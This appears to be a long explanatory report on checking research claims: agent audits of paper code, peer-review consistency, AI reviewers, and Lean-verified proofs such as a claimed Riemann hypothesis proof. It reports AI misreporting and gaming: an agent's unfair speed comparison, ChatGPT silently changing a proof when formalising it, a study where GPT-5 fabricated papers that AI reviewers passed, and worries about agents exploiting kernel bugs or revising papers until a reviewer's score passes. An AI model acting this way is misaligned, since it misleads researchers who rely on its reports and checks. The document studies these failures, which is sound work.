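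Six AI researchers checked the 144 contradictions that FabScore reported in a sample of 30 papers and confirmed 142, which gives its 98.6% precision. They did not search for contradictions that it had missed, but a comparison in the same study suggests there were many. With OpenAI's Codex in place of Claude Code, FabScore reported 337 contradictions in the same papers, and the researchers confirmed 270. If the two agents divided the papers into similar claims, Claude Code found at most 53% of the contradictions.

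Codex was more thorough but made more false accusations. Its most common mistake, in 54 cases, was to report a contradiction where the researchers saw only insufficient evidence. Chen, Zhao and colleagues used Claude Code for the full study, which is sensible for a tool that accuses people of fabrication. But because Claude Code is less thorough, the overall rate of contradictions could be well above 21.2%.

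Complaints from people who have tried to use the code could help measure what such checkers miss. *ReproRepo* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses problems that people reported on the code-sharing site GitHub to test whether agents can spot obstacles to reproducing a paper.

AI reviewers rarely catch these contradictions. FabScore found 1,027 of them in 38 of the Agents4Science papers, and the conference's AI reviews had raised concerns about only 13.8%. Most of the reviews that raised concerns cited an inconsistency within the paper, and only 4% cited a mismatch between the paper and its code.

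### Reruns of ICML 2026 papers

Agents also often fail to reproduce the claims in human researchers' papers. In July 2026 SAI, a company that reviews research, audited all 168 papers that ICML chose for oral presentation, which made up fewer than 1% of its submissions. According to 机器之心's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), a Chinese article on declining trust in conference papers, only 104 of the 168 had public code. SAI's agents reproduced more than 40% of the claims in 34 papers and more than 80% in 8. The median paper scored between 28% and 30%.

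Press accounts use different denominators for those figures. 机器之心 compares the 8 papers with 105 completed reruns, while Cheng uses the 92 papers that had at least five checkable claims. Cheng counts the other 58 of those 92 as impossible to reproduce, although some may have had up to 40% of their claims confirmed.

In many of the failures, the claim was never tested. Some code lacked essential files or depended on software that no longer worked. Four papers relied on models that their providers have since withdrawn, so nobody can repeat those experiments exactly, even if the original results were right. In another paper, a table on reliability used a judge model that was absent from the released code, and no script could generate the table. The table is therefore unsupported, though it may still be correct.

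Other claims conflicted with the released material. One paper's main claimed advantage was that its method trained only 0.77% of a model's parameters, but 6.31% of the parameters in the published model had been trained, about eight times as many. Unless the authors uploaded the wrong version, the claim is false. Neither account includes the number of failures of this kind, so we can't determine from the audit what share of the papers reported false results.

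A similar audit of NeurIPS papers suggests that missing code explains much of the problem. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues had an agent compare 100 randomly chosen papers with their code. The agent retrieved code for 87 papers, but it found the code behind every result it traced for only 8. It reported 609 discrepancies, mostly incomplete code or differences between the described method and the implemented one. Researchers checked 120 of these and judged only 1.7% to be incorrect, or 10% if trivial ones are also counted.

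A reproduction can also fail because the agent doing the checking made a mistake. In *Read Paper Write Code*, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) studied agents that try to reproduce social science results. They traced the failures both to the agents' own errors and to papers that left out necessary details. If an agent fails to reproduce a result, it is worth trying again before blaming the authors.

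Cost limits how often that is possible. 机器之心 puts the median cost of fully reproducing one of the ICML papers at about $8,900, and the cost for 17 of them at more than $100,000. That summer, a public challenge described in Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* invited people to test the conference's papers with coding agents, and offered the first 750 applicants $20 each in computing credit. Participants could spend more of their own money, but many could only have tested claims on a small scale. A method that fails in a small experiment may still work at the scale its authors used.

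Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* reports that 1,221 participants examined 2,226 papers over 19 days. An automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers and full reproduction in 266 (12%). In 23%, at least one claim was false or in dispute. Separate teams got conflicting results for 242 papers, so a single rerun by an agent does not reliably show whether a paper's claims hold or fail.

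A screener should therefore record undecided claims separately and note why each is undecided. If a file is missing, the authors can often supply it in a day. If a model is no longer available, the claim needs a replication with a different model. If the paper contradicts its own logs, the authors need to explain the contradiction, since more computing won't resolve it.

### Correct numbers and false conclusions

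Sometimes the code produces the number in the paper without measuring what the paper claims. One Agents4Science paper reported that its method succeeded 85.5% of the time, and defined success as reaching a goal within a set number of steps. FabScore found that the evaluation script started from a fixed success rate of 0.85 and added random noise. If the script saved its output, a search of the logs would find the number with the right label, and a rerun with the same seed would reproduce it. Finding the problem would require reading the code.

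In other cases the measurement is real but the comparison is unfair. For example, Claude Fable 5 first claimed that its model of atomic forces was much faster than the standard one, but it had given its own model more processor threads. Both running times would have been in the log, and rerunning the script on the same machine would have given much the same ratio.

Rerunning the code repeats the original choices, so it can reproduce a result that came from a lucky seed or leaked test data. OPERA's second neutrino measurement repeated the error of the first in the same way. To detect such errors, the screener has to change whatever might be producing the result, for example by using a new seed, fresh test data or a baseline with equal resources.

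Even a sound measurement may not support the claim based on it. In the shadow evaluations by Kirgis and colleagues, one agent generalised from a few failed detection methods to all possible ones. Checking its numbers could not have exposed this mistake.

Screeners with little time should trace the headline claim to the one or two numbers it depends on and ask what else could have produced them. For Fable 5's claim about speed, the numbers came mostly from the extra threads.

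## What human and AI reviewers catch and miss

Reviewers have to judge whether a paper's numbers support its conclusion, because tracing the numbers cannot show this. The reviewers are usually a few human referees and, increasingly, an AI as well. Researchers can test them by giving the same paper to two groups and comparing the verdicts, or by planting known errors in a manuscript and counting how many the reviewers find.

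### The same papers before two committees

NeurIPS ran the first kind of test in 2014 and again in 2021. Cortes and Lawrence, who organised the 2014 experiment as programme chairs, describe it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). They randomly chose about 10% of submissions and sent each one to two separate committees. Of the 166 papers that completed the process, both committees accepted 22 and both rejected 101. The committees disagreed on the other 43 (25.9%).

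The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment with 882 papers without telling the committees. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* that the committees disagreed on 203 papers, or 23.0%. That figure counts 118 papers as agreements because their authors withdrew them after seeing the first reviews. Among the remaining 764, the committees disagreed on 26.6%.

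The two committees agreed on about three-quarters of papers, mostly because both rejected most of what they read. If two committees each accept a share p of papers at random, they will disagree on a share 2p(1 − p). At the 2021 acceptance rate of 22.7%, that is 35.1%, so the real committees disagreed only about a third less often than random ones would have. When one committee accepted a paper, the other rejected it 50.6% of the time.

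The two committees agreed least on the most admired papers. NeurIPS selects a small share of accepted papers for special presentation. Of the papers both committees reviewed in 2021, one committee chose 29 and the other chose 25. They agreed on three, and random selection would have produced about one. A referee's enthusiasm is therefore poor evidence that a result is a breakthrough.

To find out where the disagreement came from, Cortes and Lawrence modelled each reviewer's score as a sum of three parts:

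score = quality that all reviewers perceive + the reviewer's general generosity + the reviewer's personal opinion of this paper

The part of the score that reviewers shared had a variance of 1.28, compared with 0.24 for generosity and 1.27 for personal opinion. Once the chairs had corrected for generous and harsh markers, about half of the variation in scores was opinion that other reviewers did not share. Much of that opinion probably concerned novelty or interest rather than truth. The 2021 chairs mention a possibly fatal flaw in only six of the papers on which the committees split. The conference rejected four of these, including one that a committee had picked for special presentation. It accepted the other two, where the committees disagreed about whether the flaw was fatal.

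Cortes and Lawrence also checked how many citations the 2014 papers had after seven years. Among 414 accepted papers, the reviewers' scores had no detectable relationship with citations. Among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere, those with lower scores tended to have fewer citations. Citations measure attention more than correctness, but the pattern suggests that reviewers recognise weak work better than they distinguish good work from excellent work.

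Even perfect agreement between reviewers would not show that they are accurate. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that both choose papers by the number of references. The committees would agree with each other but often be wrong. Measuring accuracy requires papers with known faults.

### Errors planted in manuscripts

*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) describes the best-known test of this kind, which involved 607 reviewers for the BMJ, a leading medical journal. The researchers inserted nine major and five minor methodological errors into each of three papers and sent all three to every reviewer during the study. On average, reviewers found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or about 30%.

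Reviewers most often caught biased randomisation, an error in which patients were not assigned to treatments truly at random. More than 60% of reviewers noticed it, so the average detection rate for the other eight errors was at most 30%.

More reviewers would help, but less than their average detection rate suggests. If each of three reviewers had an independent 30% chance of catching any given error, the three together would catch 66% of errors. If instead half the errors were easy, with a 50% chance of detection, and half were hard, with a 10% chance, each reviewer would still catch 30% on average. But the three together would catch only 57%, and they would miss nearly three-quarters of the hard errors.

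Reviewers who took a training course found more major errors than the control group, but the benefit had disappeared six months later, according to a summary by ASAPbio, a non-profit that promotes preprints and open review in biology. Cochrane, which assesses medical evidence, examined ten studies of reviewer training and concluded that it may slightly improve error detection.

Giving reviewers specific questions looks more promising. *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* describes a test with 119 researchers who had never refereed a clinical trial. Each used an online tool to assess one manuscript on nine points, such as whether the authors had switched the trial's main outcome. They classified an average of 6.39 points correctly, compared with 5.03 for the journals' usual review. The test measured how well reviewers detect incomplete reporting,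 which matters but is not the same as a wrong result.

The AI system at AAAI's 2026 conference also worked through a fixed series of questions. To test it, Biswas and colleagues had a language model insert 783 errors into papers from the previous year's conference, one per copy. They compared the system's reviews with reviews generated by a single request, and another model judged whether each review had identified the inserted error.

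| Kind of error | Number planted | Found by a single request | Found by the staged system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story: the problem and how the paper frames it | 153 | 35% | 67% |
| Presentation | 173 | 42% | 57% |
| Evaluations | 159 | 52% | 75% |
| Correctness | 144 | 61% | 76% |
| Significance | 154 | 26% | 45% |
| All | 783 | 43% | 64% |

The system's overall detection rate was about twice that of the BMJ reviewers, but the comparison is not fair because the papers came from different fields and errors written by one language model may be unusually easy for another to notice. A fair comparison would give people and models the same altered papers. The test also did not measure how often the system reported nonexistent errors, so a reviewer who objected to everything would score 100%.

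The system also found errors that it left out of the finished review. The stage that judges significance caught 53% of the significance errors, but the review mentioned only 45%. A screener who can see the intermediate notes should read them, at least for important claims.

### Nearly 3,000 criticisms, one at a time

Planted errors show what reviewers miss. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) examines how often their criticisms are right. The team recruited 45 scientists, who spent 469 hours judging 2,960 criticisms from reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals, covering the physical, biological and health sciences. The human reviews were the official ones published by the journals. The AI reviews came from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, which read the pre-review manuscripts, along with supplementary files and code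 where available.

A scientist from the paper's subfield first decided whether each criticism was correct. If it was, they rated its significance as 0, 1 or 2, with 1 for matters such as typos and style. If it scored at least 1, they judged whether the reviewer had given enough evidence. They also named the best and worst human reviewers of each paper.

| Reviewer | Correct | Average significance, 0 to 2 | Enough evidence | Correct, highly significant and well evidenced |
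|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer of each paper | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Worst human reviewer of each paper | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

The AI reviewers' share of incorrect criticisms was about twice the best human reviewer's, but their correct criticisms mattered more. On the combined measure, GPT-5.2 beat the best human reviewer. The other two models also scored higher than the best human, but by margins small enough to be due to chance.

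The instructions may have helped the models. Kim and colleagues required them to quote evidence for every point, which human referees seldom do, and limited them to five criticisms per paper. Human reviewers made 8.8 on average and may have included more trivial ones. But the limit may matter little, because raising it to fifteen in a later automated test of GPT-5.4 did not lower the average quality of the model's criticisms.

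The ratings are somewhat noisy. When a second scientist judged the criticisms of 27 papers, the two scientists agreed on correctness 85.8% of the time but on significance only 59.9%. The models' advantage in significance is probably real, since it appeared for all three models, but it depends on the judgment on which experts agreed least.

The scientists explained many of the low marks in written comments. The most common complaint, made in 54 comments, was that an AI reviewer lacked knowledge of normal practice in the field. For example, GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for omitting details that outsiders would need to reproduce the analysis. The paper did omit them, but the expert explained that CERN collaborations ordinarily keep such details internal. In 37 comments, the scientist pointed out that the paper contained something the AI reviewer had called missing. Claude Opus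 4.5, for example, wrote that an air pollution study had not corrected a known bias in climate models, although the paper included an equation and several lines of text on the correction.

The models were better at laborious checks. Scientists praised their attention to statistics and method in 45 comments and their reading of the submitted code in 28. GPT-5.2 compared the formula, algorithm and code in one physics paper and found that readers could not tell which version the researchers had run. The expert was impressed and admitted not checking code regularly because it takes so long.

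Every paper in this study eventually appeared in a selective journal, so the results mainly describe how reviewers criticise reasonably sound work and cannot show how often a reviewer would stop a false breakthrough.

### Why three models add less than three reviewers

About a quarter of the AI criticisms matched nothing in the human reviews, and 82% of those were correct. One AI reviewer can therefore add valid criticisms that a human panel missed. A second and third add less, because the models' criticisms tend to overlap.

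Kim and colleagues paired each criticism from one reviewer with each criticism from another and counted how often both made the same point about the same part of the paper. The criticisms matched in 21.0% of pairs from two AI reviewers and 3.1% of pairs from two human reviewers.

Part of that gap comes from the length of the reviews. AI reviews contained 4.2 criticisms on average, about half as many as human reviews, so each human criticism was paired with more unrelated ones. Multiplying the overlap rates by the average number of criticisms per review gives about 0.9 matches for each AI criticism in another model's review, and about 0.3 for each human criticism in another person's. By this rough measure, the models overlap about three times as much as people do, rather than seven times as much.

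The human figure is also uncertain. A language model sorted the 65,704 pairs, and in a trial it wrongly matched about 3% of the pairs that were different. That error rate is as large as the human overlap. Kim and colleagues corrected for it statistically, but they had estimated it from only 164 human-labelled pairs.

One AI reviewer made about 27% of the criticisms that a human reviewer made. A panel of all three models would have made 61% of them if the models had succeeded and failed independently (1 − 0.73³). The panel actually made 46%, about what two independent reviewers would. Some of the shortfall would occur with people too, because certain problems are hard for anyone to spot.

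These models came from three different companies. Three copies of one model would probably overlap even more, since they share training and many blind spots. If three similar models approve a paper, the second and third approvals add little to the first. A human specialist, a different kind of model or a rerun of the code would be a better use of effort.

### What the AAAI participants thought

At AAAI, authors and committee members could see a clearly labelled AI review next to the human ones. Biswas and colleagues asked them to rate both kinds of review on a scale from −2 to 2, and received 5,834 responses. The AI reviews did better on six of nine criteria, with the largest leads for identifying technical errors (0.67 points) and raising points the respondent had not considered (0.61). But respondents also found the AI reviews more likely to overemphasise minor issues and to contain technical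 errors.

The averages are probably biased toward the AI reviews. Authors supplied 65% of the ratings of human reviews but only 29% of the ratings of AI reviews, and an author may resent a human reviewer whose low score got the paper rejected, while the AI reviews carried no scores. Committee members, who had less reason for resentment, showed a weaker preference for the AI reviews. Participation was also voluntary, so people with strong opinions may be overrepresented.

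Asked about the AI reviews alone, 53.9% of respondents called them useful and 20.2% did not. Among committee members, 46.6% agreed the AI review found problems a human would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed it overlooked points a human would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said it changed their view of the paper.

The most frequent complaint in the written comments was poor judgment of novelty, significance and impact. In the planted-error test, the system also missed errors about significance more often than any other kind. This is a problem for screening breakthroughs, because a claimed breakthrough is partly a claim about significance.

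### Fabricated papers with passing scores

People made the decisions in the AAAI trial, but *BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tested what could happen if AI reviewers made them. GPT-5 wrote machine learning papers without running any experiments, inventing data and using various ways to make weak or missing evidence look convincing. Three older OpenAI models, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, then reviewed and scored the papers.

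Jiang and colleagues used 200 real submissions to ICLR 2025 to set the passing mark so that the panel would accept roughly the same share as the conference, about 32%. At that mark, the panel accepted 32% to 67% of the fabricated papers, depending on how GPT-5 had presented them. A slightly lower mark, based on a paper's estimated chance of acceptance by human reviewers, raised the range to 49% to 82%. Papers that emphasised extraordinary improvements were accepted most often.

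A screen that accepts fabricated papers more often than real ones increases the proportion that are fabricated. If 10% of submissions are fabricated, and the panel accepts 52% of those and 32% of the rest, then about 15% of accepted papers are fabricated. The 52% figure is for papers that combined all of the presentation techniques.

The reviewers sometimes noticed a problem and gave a passing score anyway. Depending on the presentation, o3 raised integrity concerns about 26% to 51% of the papers and gave 26% to 52% of those a score high enough for acceptance. The other two models raised such concerns about fewer than one paper in ten. o4-mini still gave a passing score to at least half of the papers it flagged, though it flagged only a few in each group.

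Asking the reviewers to look for fabrication did not solve this. On a mixed set of 50 real and 50 fabricated papers, adding that instruction raised the share of papers with at least one integrity concern from 57% to 86%, but it also raised the share accepted from 28% to 44%. With the instruction, o3 flagged 82% of the fabricated papers and 45% of the real ones, while the other two models flagged none of the fabricated papers.

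Jiang and colleagues tested AI reviewers using a single reading, with no literature search or access to code. Current models would probably do better, and so might a staged system like AAAI's. The study did not test human reviewers, who might also have been fooled. AI reviewers missed most of the contradictions that FabScore found in conference papers. Giving them the logs and code would probably help, as it did in the tests by Luo and colleagues.

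### When the answer key is wrong

Reviewers can also reject correct work, and this becomes a larger problem as AI systems become more capable than the people who grade their work. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) gave AI agents 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics, with problems and answers supplied by experts. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, and an expert in a neighbouring specialty considerably longer.

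GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them, but Chandra and colleagues initially gave it a lower score because they judged that it had made errors in several more problems. When they consulted the experts, they found subtle mistakes in the original solutions to those problems. After the experts corrected these, Astra's answer was right in every case.

Suppose an agent is right on 98% of problems, the answer key is right on 94%, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on about 8% of problems, and the agent will be right in roughly three-quarters of those disagreements. A marker who trusts the key will therefore reject a correct answer in most disagreements.

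Trusting the agent automatically would also be a mistake. Without internet access, Astra dismissed two solvable problems as impossible. An AI reviewer with the same tendency could confidently reject a sound result. Comparing the expert's answer with the agent's can also miss errors, because if both make the same mistake, nobody has a reason to look again.

Chandra and colleagues could settle these disputes because each problem had a definite answer that someone could recalculate. Most objections in peer review are harder to resolve. For example, a calculation can't settle a referee's objection that a paper lacks novelty.

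### Using the criticisms without the verdict

An AI reviewer is most useful when it raises objections that others can check. The expert could dismiss the complaint about the air pollution paper by pointing to the lines that answered it. People could confirm the flaw that an AI reviewer found in the cryptography preprint by comparing the preprint's construction with its definition. The value of such a criticism does not depend on how reliable the reviewer is in general. At the rates Kim and colleagues measured, a review with four criticisms contains fewer than one incorrect criticism on average, which is worth accepting for the chance of finding a fatal error.

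Many objections in ordinary reviews are harder to check. Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2026), in *Peerify*, extracted 800 claims from reviews of NeurIPS and ICLR papers and classified 356 as subjective. They could not settle 359 of the 800 by comparing them with the manuscripts. When five fairly small language models did this checking from selected passages, the best one matched the reference labels only about half the time. For now, a person should check any criticism that could overturn an important claim. A screener can make this easier by asking the AI reviewer to name the equation, table or line of code at fault and explain what would change if the objection were correct.

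Letting the AI reviewer decide acceptance is riskier. The number of criticisms is a poor guide to whether a claim is true, since the models found at least two things to criticise in papers that went on to appear in *Nature* journals. Someone has to decide which objections matter, and the studies repeatedly found that the models were weak at this. The models misjudged what particular fields consider normal, the AAAI system was worst at catching errors about significance, and the reviewers in *BadScientist* gave passing scores to papers they had questioned.

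An AI reviewer would be more consistent than the NeurIPS committees, which often contradicted each other, but it would also repeat its mistakes. Cortes and Lawrence point out that varied errors can stop a whole type of paper from being rejected everywhere. In 2021, a paper that one NeurIPS committee had rejected had a 14.9% chance of being accepted by the other. If every conference used the same AI reviewer, an unusual but correct paper that it misjudged would have little chance of acceptance anywhere.

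A predictable reviewer is also easier to exploit. Some AAAI respondents worried that authors would write for the AI reviewer's preferences rather than improve the science. A research agent can revise its paper against the same reviewer until the score is high enough, which amounts to reporting the best of many attempts. If the reviewer lists objections instead of giving a score, the agent gains less from these revisions, because a person still has to decide whether the paper has answered the objections.

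## What a machine-checked proof settles

Referees often disagree about whether a paper is right, and someone still has to check an AI reviewer's objections. Mathematicians can instead run a proof through a proof checker, whose result does not depend on who runs it. On 21 November 2026, the communities behind the proof checker Lean and its main library declared a proof of the Riemann hypothesis correct. Its author had released it the day before, without a readable account of the argument.

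### From a formal statement to the kernel

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs as well as ordinary software. For example, someone can use it to prove that the sum of two even numbers, a and b, is even. Lean's library defines a number as even if it equals r + r for some r. The person writing the proof assumes a = r + r and b = s + s, gives r + s as the number whose double is a + b, and shows that (r + r) + (s + s) = (r + s) + (r + s) by the rules of addition.

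People who write proofs in Lean rarely spell out routine steps, such as rearranging a sum. Instead, they call a tactic, a small program that looks for those steps. Lean expands the result into a completely explicit proof, and another small program, the kernel, checks each step against a fixed list of logical rules. The tactic may contain bugs, and an AI system may have found the argument in a way nobody understands, but a kernel that works properly will still reject any proof of a false theorem.

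Thomas Hales, who proved the Kepler conjecture about the densest way to stack spheres, turned to formal proof because a panel of referees spent years on his argument and could say only that they were 99% certain it was correct. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026), he explains that a formal proof is worked out down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. This takes so many steps that people generally leave the checking to a computer.

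The formal statement may still differ from the one the author had in mind. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the Xena blog. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. Someone might write it in Lean as:

∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n

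This reads "for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ". The formal statement is false, though it looks right, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean will still accept it as a statement, but nobody will be able to prove it.

A mistake that makes the statement too easy to prove is more dangerous, because the proof then succeeds. The twin prime conjecture says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. In ordinary arithmetic, this can be stated as follows: for every N, there are two different primes p and q above N with (p − q)² ≤ 4. But if the author declares p and q as natural numbers, Lean evaluates 5 − 7 as 0, because natural numbers cannot be negative. Any two different primes above N then satisfy the condition if p is the smaller one, so the formal statement follows from Euclid's proof that there are infinitely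 many primes.

### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all its zeros have real part ½, apart from the well-understood ones at −2, −4, −6 and so on. If he was right, the standard estimate of how many primes lie below a given number is about as accurate as it could be.

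On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's model Claude. It consisted of a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean. Alpöge said that a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages and was unfit to post. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he later called this figure a joke, and that the real length is about 60,000 pages, which is still too long for any referee to read.

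A screener who went by the record of past claims would have expected the proof to fail. As Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, people claim to have proved the hypothesis every year, and almost all of them are wrong. If one claim in 1,000 is right, a claim that passed the example check from earlier would still have only a 2% chance of being right. A claim that passed a Lean check instead would have a 99% chance, if that check passes just one wrong proof in 100,000. Nobody has measured the real error rate, but it has to be about this low for a certificate to outweigh such a poor record.

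Eight days before Alpöge's release, Buzzard had published four questions to ask about any Lean proof, particularly one that an AI system has written. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities answered all four. (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics, which human experts review.)

### Buzzard's four questions

The Riemann hypothesis was an easy case for checking that the formal statement matches the informal one, because Mathlib already contained a short formal statement that experts in Lean and number theory had vetted. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes the project behind it. People wrote the statement before the proof existed, so nobody could have adjusted it to make the proof work.

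Other theorems are much harder to state. Just stating the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, in Lean took more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib. Buzzard also discusses the company Axiom's proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of all finite symmetries. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library that AI systems wrote. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the list's exceptional cases, and says the best evidence for the statement is that Axiom's code proves it.

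That argument is reasonable up to a point, although it sounds circular. A slip in one definition would probably drop a real group from the list, making the theorem false and therefore impossible to prove. But the argument does not rule out a slip that makes the theorem too easy, as in the twin prime example, so someone should still read the 5,600 lines.

**Does the code compile?** The code compiles if Lean processes the whole library without errors, which can take a lot of hardware. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out of memory. He declined to make any claims about the proof until the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He had also put the code in an isolated environment (a sandbox), because AI-generated code could in theory delete his files. For the Riemann proof,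 dozens of people reported within a day that they had compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof file.

**Does the code prove that statement?** A library can contain a theorem called "RiemannHypothesis" that proves something else, for example because a file has redefined a key term. An author can assume too much. If a theorem assumes that some natural number is less than 0, any conclusion follows, and Lean will accept the proof. An author can also declare an unproved claim to be an axiom. On the Lean users' forum, Jason Rute (2025) thought an axiom might be acceptable for an important earlier result that was too hard to formalise, but estimated that each one makes a proof twice as hard to trust.

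To rule out a substituted statement, the communities wrote a separate file containing only the statement of the Riemann hypothesis and importing only Mathlib. Two independent programs, comparator and con-leche, compared that statement with the final theorem in Alpöge's library and found them identical. Eleven months earlier, Rute had not known whether comparator was ready for use.

The answer covers only the original hypothesis. Alpöge's library also proves the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which extends the claim to the Dirichlet L-functions, a larger family of functions. According to *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an online map of the code, the library has 175,187 files, but the whole claim is in two of them, one that states the results and one that proves them by citing the other files. A reader who wants to rely on the generalised version therefore has to check a short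 file that Mathlib's reviewers did not vet.

**Does the proof exploit a fault in the kernel?** In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Breitner, the creator of con-leche, writes that people had found very few serious kernel bugs for many years, until AI models became good at finding them in 2026. Some Lean users began to worry that an agent might find it easier to exploit a bug than to prove a hard theorem. Breitner had not seen an agent do this unless someone asked it to. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a LessWrong post, announces a wager on whether, within a year, an AI-written proof with a subtle flaw will pass comparator and fool experienced Lean users for at least 48 hours.

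The usual defence is to run the exported proof through several checkers written by different people. Lean's developers (2026) point out that disagreements between two kernels expose bugs that neither would reveal alone. The Riemann proof passed Lean's kernel and several outside checkers written in different programming languages. These checks used an inert export, so malicious code in the original files could not interfere.

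Different checkers provide a better second opinion than different AI reviewers, whose criticisms overlap heavily. But the checkers all implement the same logic, so a flaw in it would affect them all. Con-leche and another checker, con-ron, address this risk because each comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem. That guarantee assumes set theory is sound, as most of mathematics does.

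### A human proof of the same theorem

On the day Alpöge released his code, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted *Hurried Announcement* (2026), which introduced a draft by Alessandro Masullo, produced without AI, that also aimed to prove the generalised hypothesis. Brian Conrad, an expert whose judgment Vakil trusted, had been studying the draft for months and thought it looked good so far. The plan had been to spend a year polishing it and showing it to more people, but Alpöge's announcement changed that.

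The draft was 940 pages long. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Vakil added an update about eight hours later, after several people had written to him about problems they had found with the help of different AI models. According to IANS (2026), Vakil thought Masullo would have to resolve these problems before anyone could accept the proof.

The problems may be repairable. Andrew Wiles's 1993 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem had a serious gap, which he fixed with Richard Taylor's help about a year later. Alpöge's result does not show that Masullo's proof is correct, because a true theorem can have wrong proofs.

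Readers of the draft can discuss whether the reasoning in particular passages works, and they will learn some number theory even if the proof fails. That is one advantage it has over the 17 million lines of the Lean proof, which leave little to discuss at that level. An invalid step could remain in the Lean proof only if every checker that passed it were faulty.

### When the written proof and the Lean proof differ

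AI companies often release a paper together with a Lean version, but the Lean version can compile even when the paper's proof is wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) demonstrate this in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. One of their examples uses the polynomial p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1, which is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT a flawed proof of this fact, based on the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because it equals −1 at x = 0, while p(0) = 1. When asked to translate the proof into Lean, ChatGPT used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without flagging the change, and the code compiled. A reader who treated the Lean code as a check on the original proof would have wrongly accepted that proof.

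When an AI system revises its Lean code until it compiles, the resulting proof can differ from the written one. The system uses the written proof as a guide, but nothing in the procedure tests whether the two arguments agree. If the written proof has a gap, the system has to find a way around it to succeed.

The main case Bastounis and colleagues discuss is OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. OpenAI announced the proof in September 2026 with a long paper and a Lean version. Bastounis and colleagues were the first to report a mismatch between the two, and they found two differences.

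One difference between the paper and the Lean proof is in an estimate for solving an auxiliary equation. The paper requires control of m + 4 derivatives of the input to control m derivatives of the solution, while the corresponding Lean theorem requires m + 5. The Lean proof needs the extra derivative because it sums a series whose terms shrink like 1/(1+|k|)⁴, while the terms in the paper's series shrink like 1/(1+|k|)³. The other difference is in a bound on the effect of pressure. The Lean proof uses a different method to prove a different inequality, and its bound includes a quantity that the paper's does not.

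Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, and they do not claim that the paper is wrong. The first difference looks harmless, because the input is smooth (it has derivatives of every order) and the Lean proof reaches the final theorem with the weaker estimate. OpenAI had described the code as a formalisation of the paper's results, which it can be even if it proves them by a different argument. But a mathematician who wants to reuse the paper's sharper estimate cannot cite the Lean code for it, and still needs somebody to referee the page where it appears.

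The paper also proves that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, and that the general problem is harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. This worst-case result rules out a perfect automatic translator, but it is little help in estimating how often a good one will misread an ordinary paper.

### Navier–Stokes with and without a force

Even a proof that passes every test may answer a less interesting question than the one in its headline. The Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's seven Millennium Prize Problems, is to determine whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly must always continue to do so, or whether its speed can become infinite in a finite time, which mathematicians call blowup. Under the official rules, a proof that smooth motion always continues must be for a fluid with no external force, while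 a proof that it can break down may include a smooth one.

OpenAI proved that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up when an external force acts on the fluid. The proof is correct and answers the official problem. But a mathematician who can choose the force as well as the starting motion has much more freedom to construct a blowup. After the announcement, it was still an open question whether a fluid can blow up without an external force, and a reader who saw only "Navier–Stokes solved" would not have known that.

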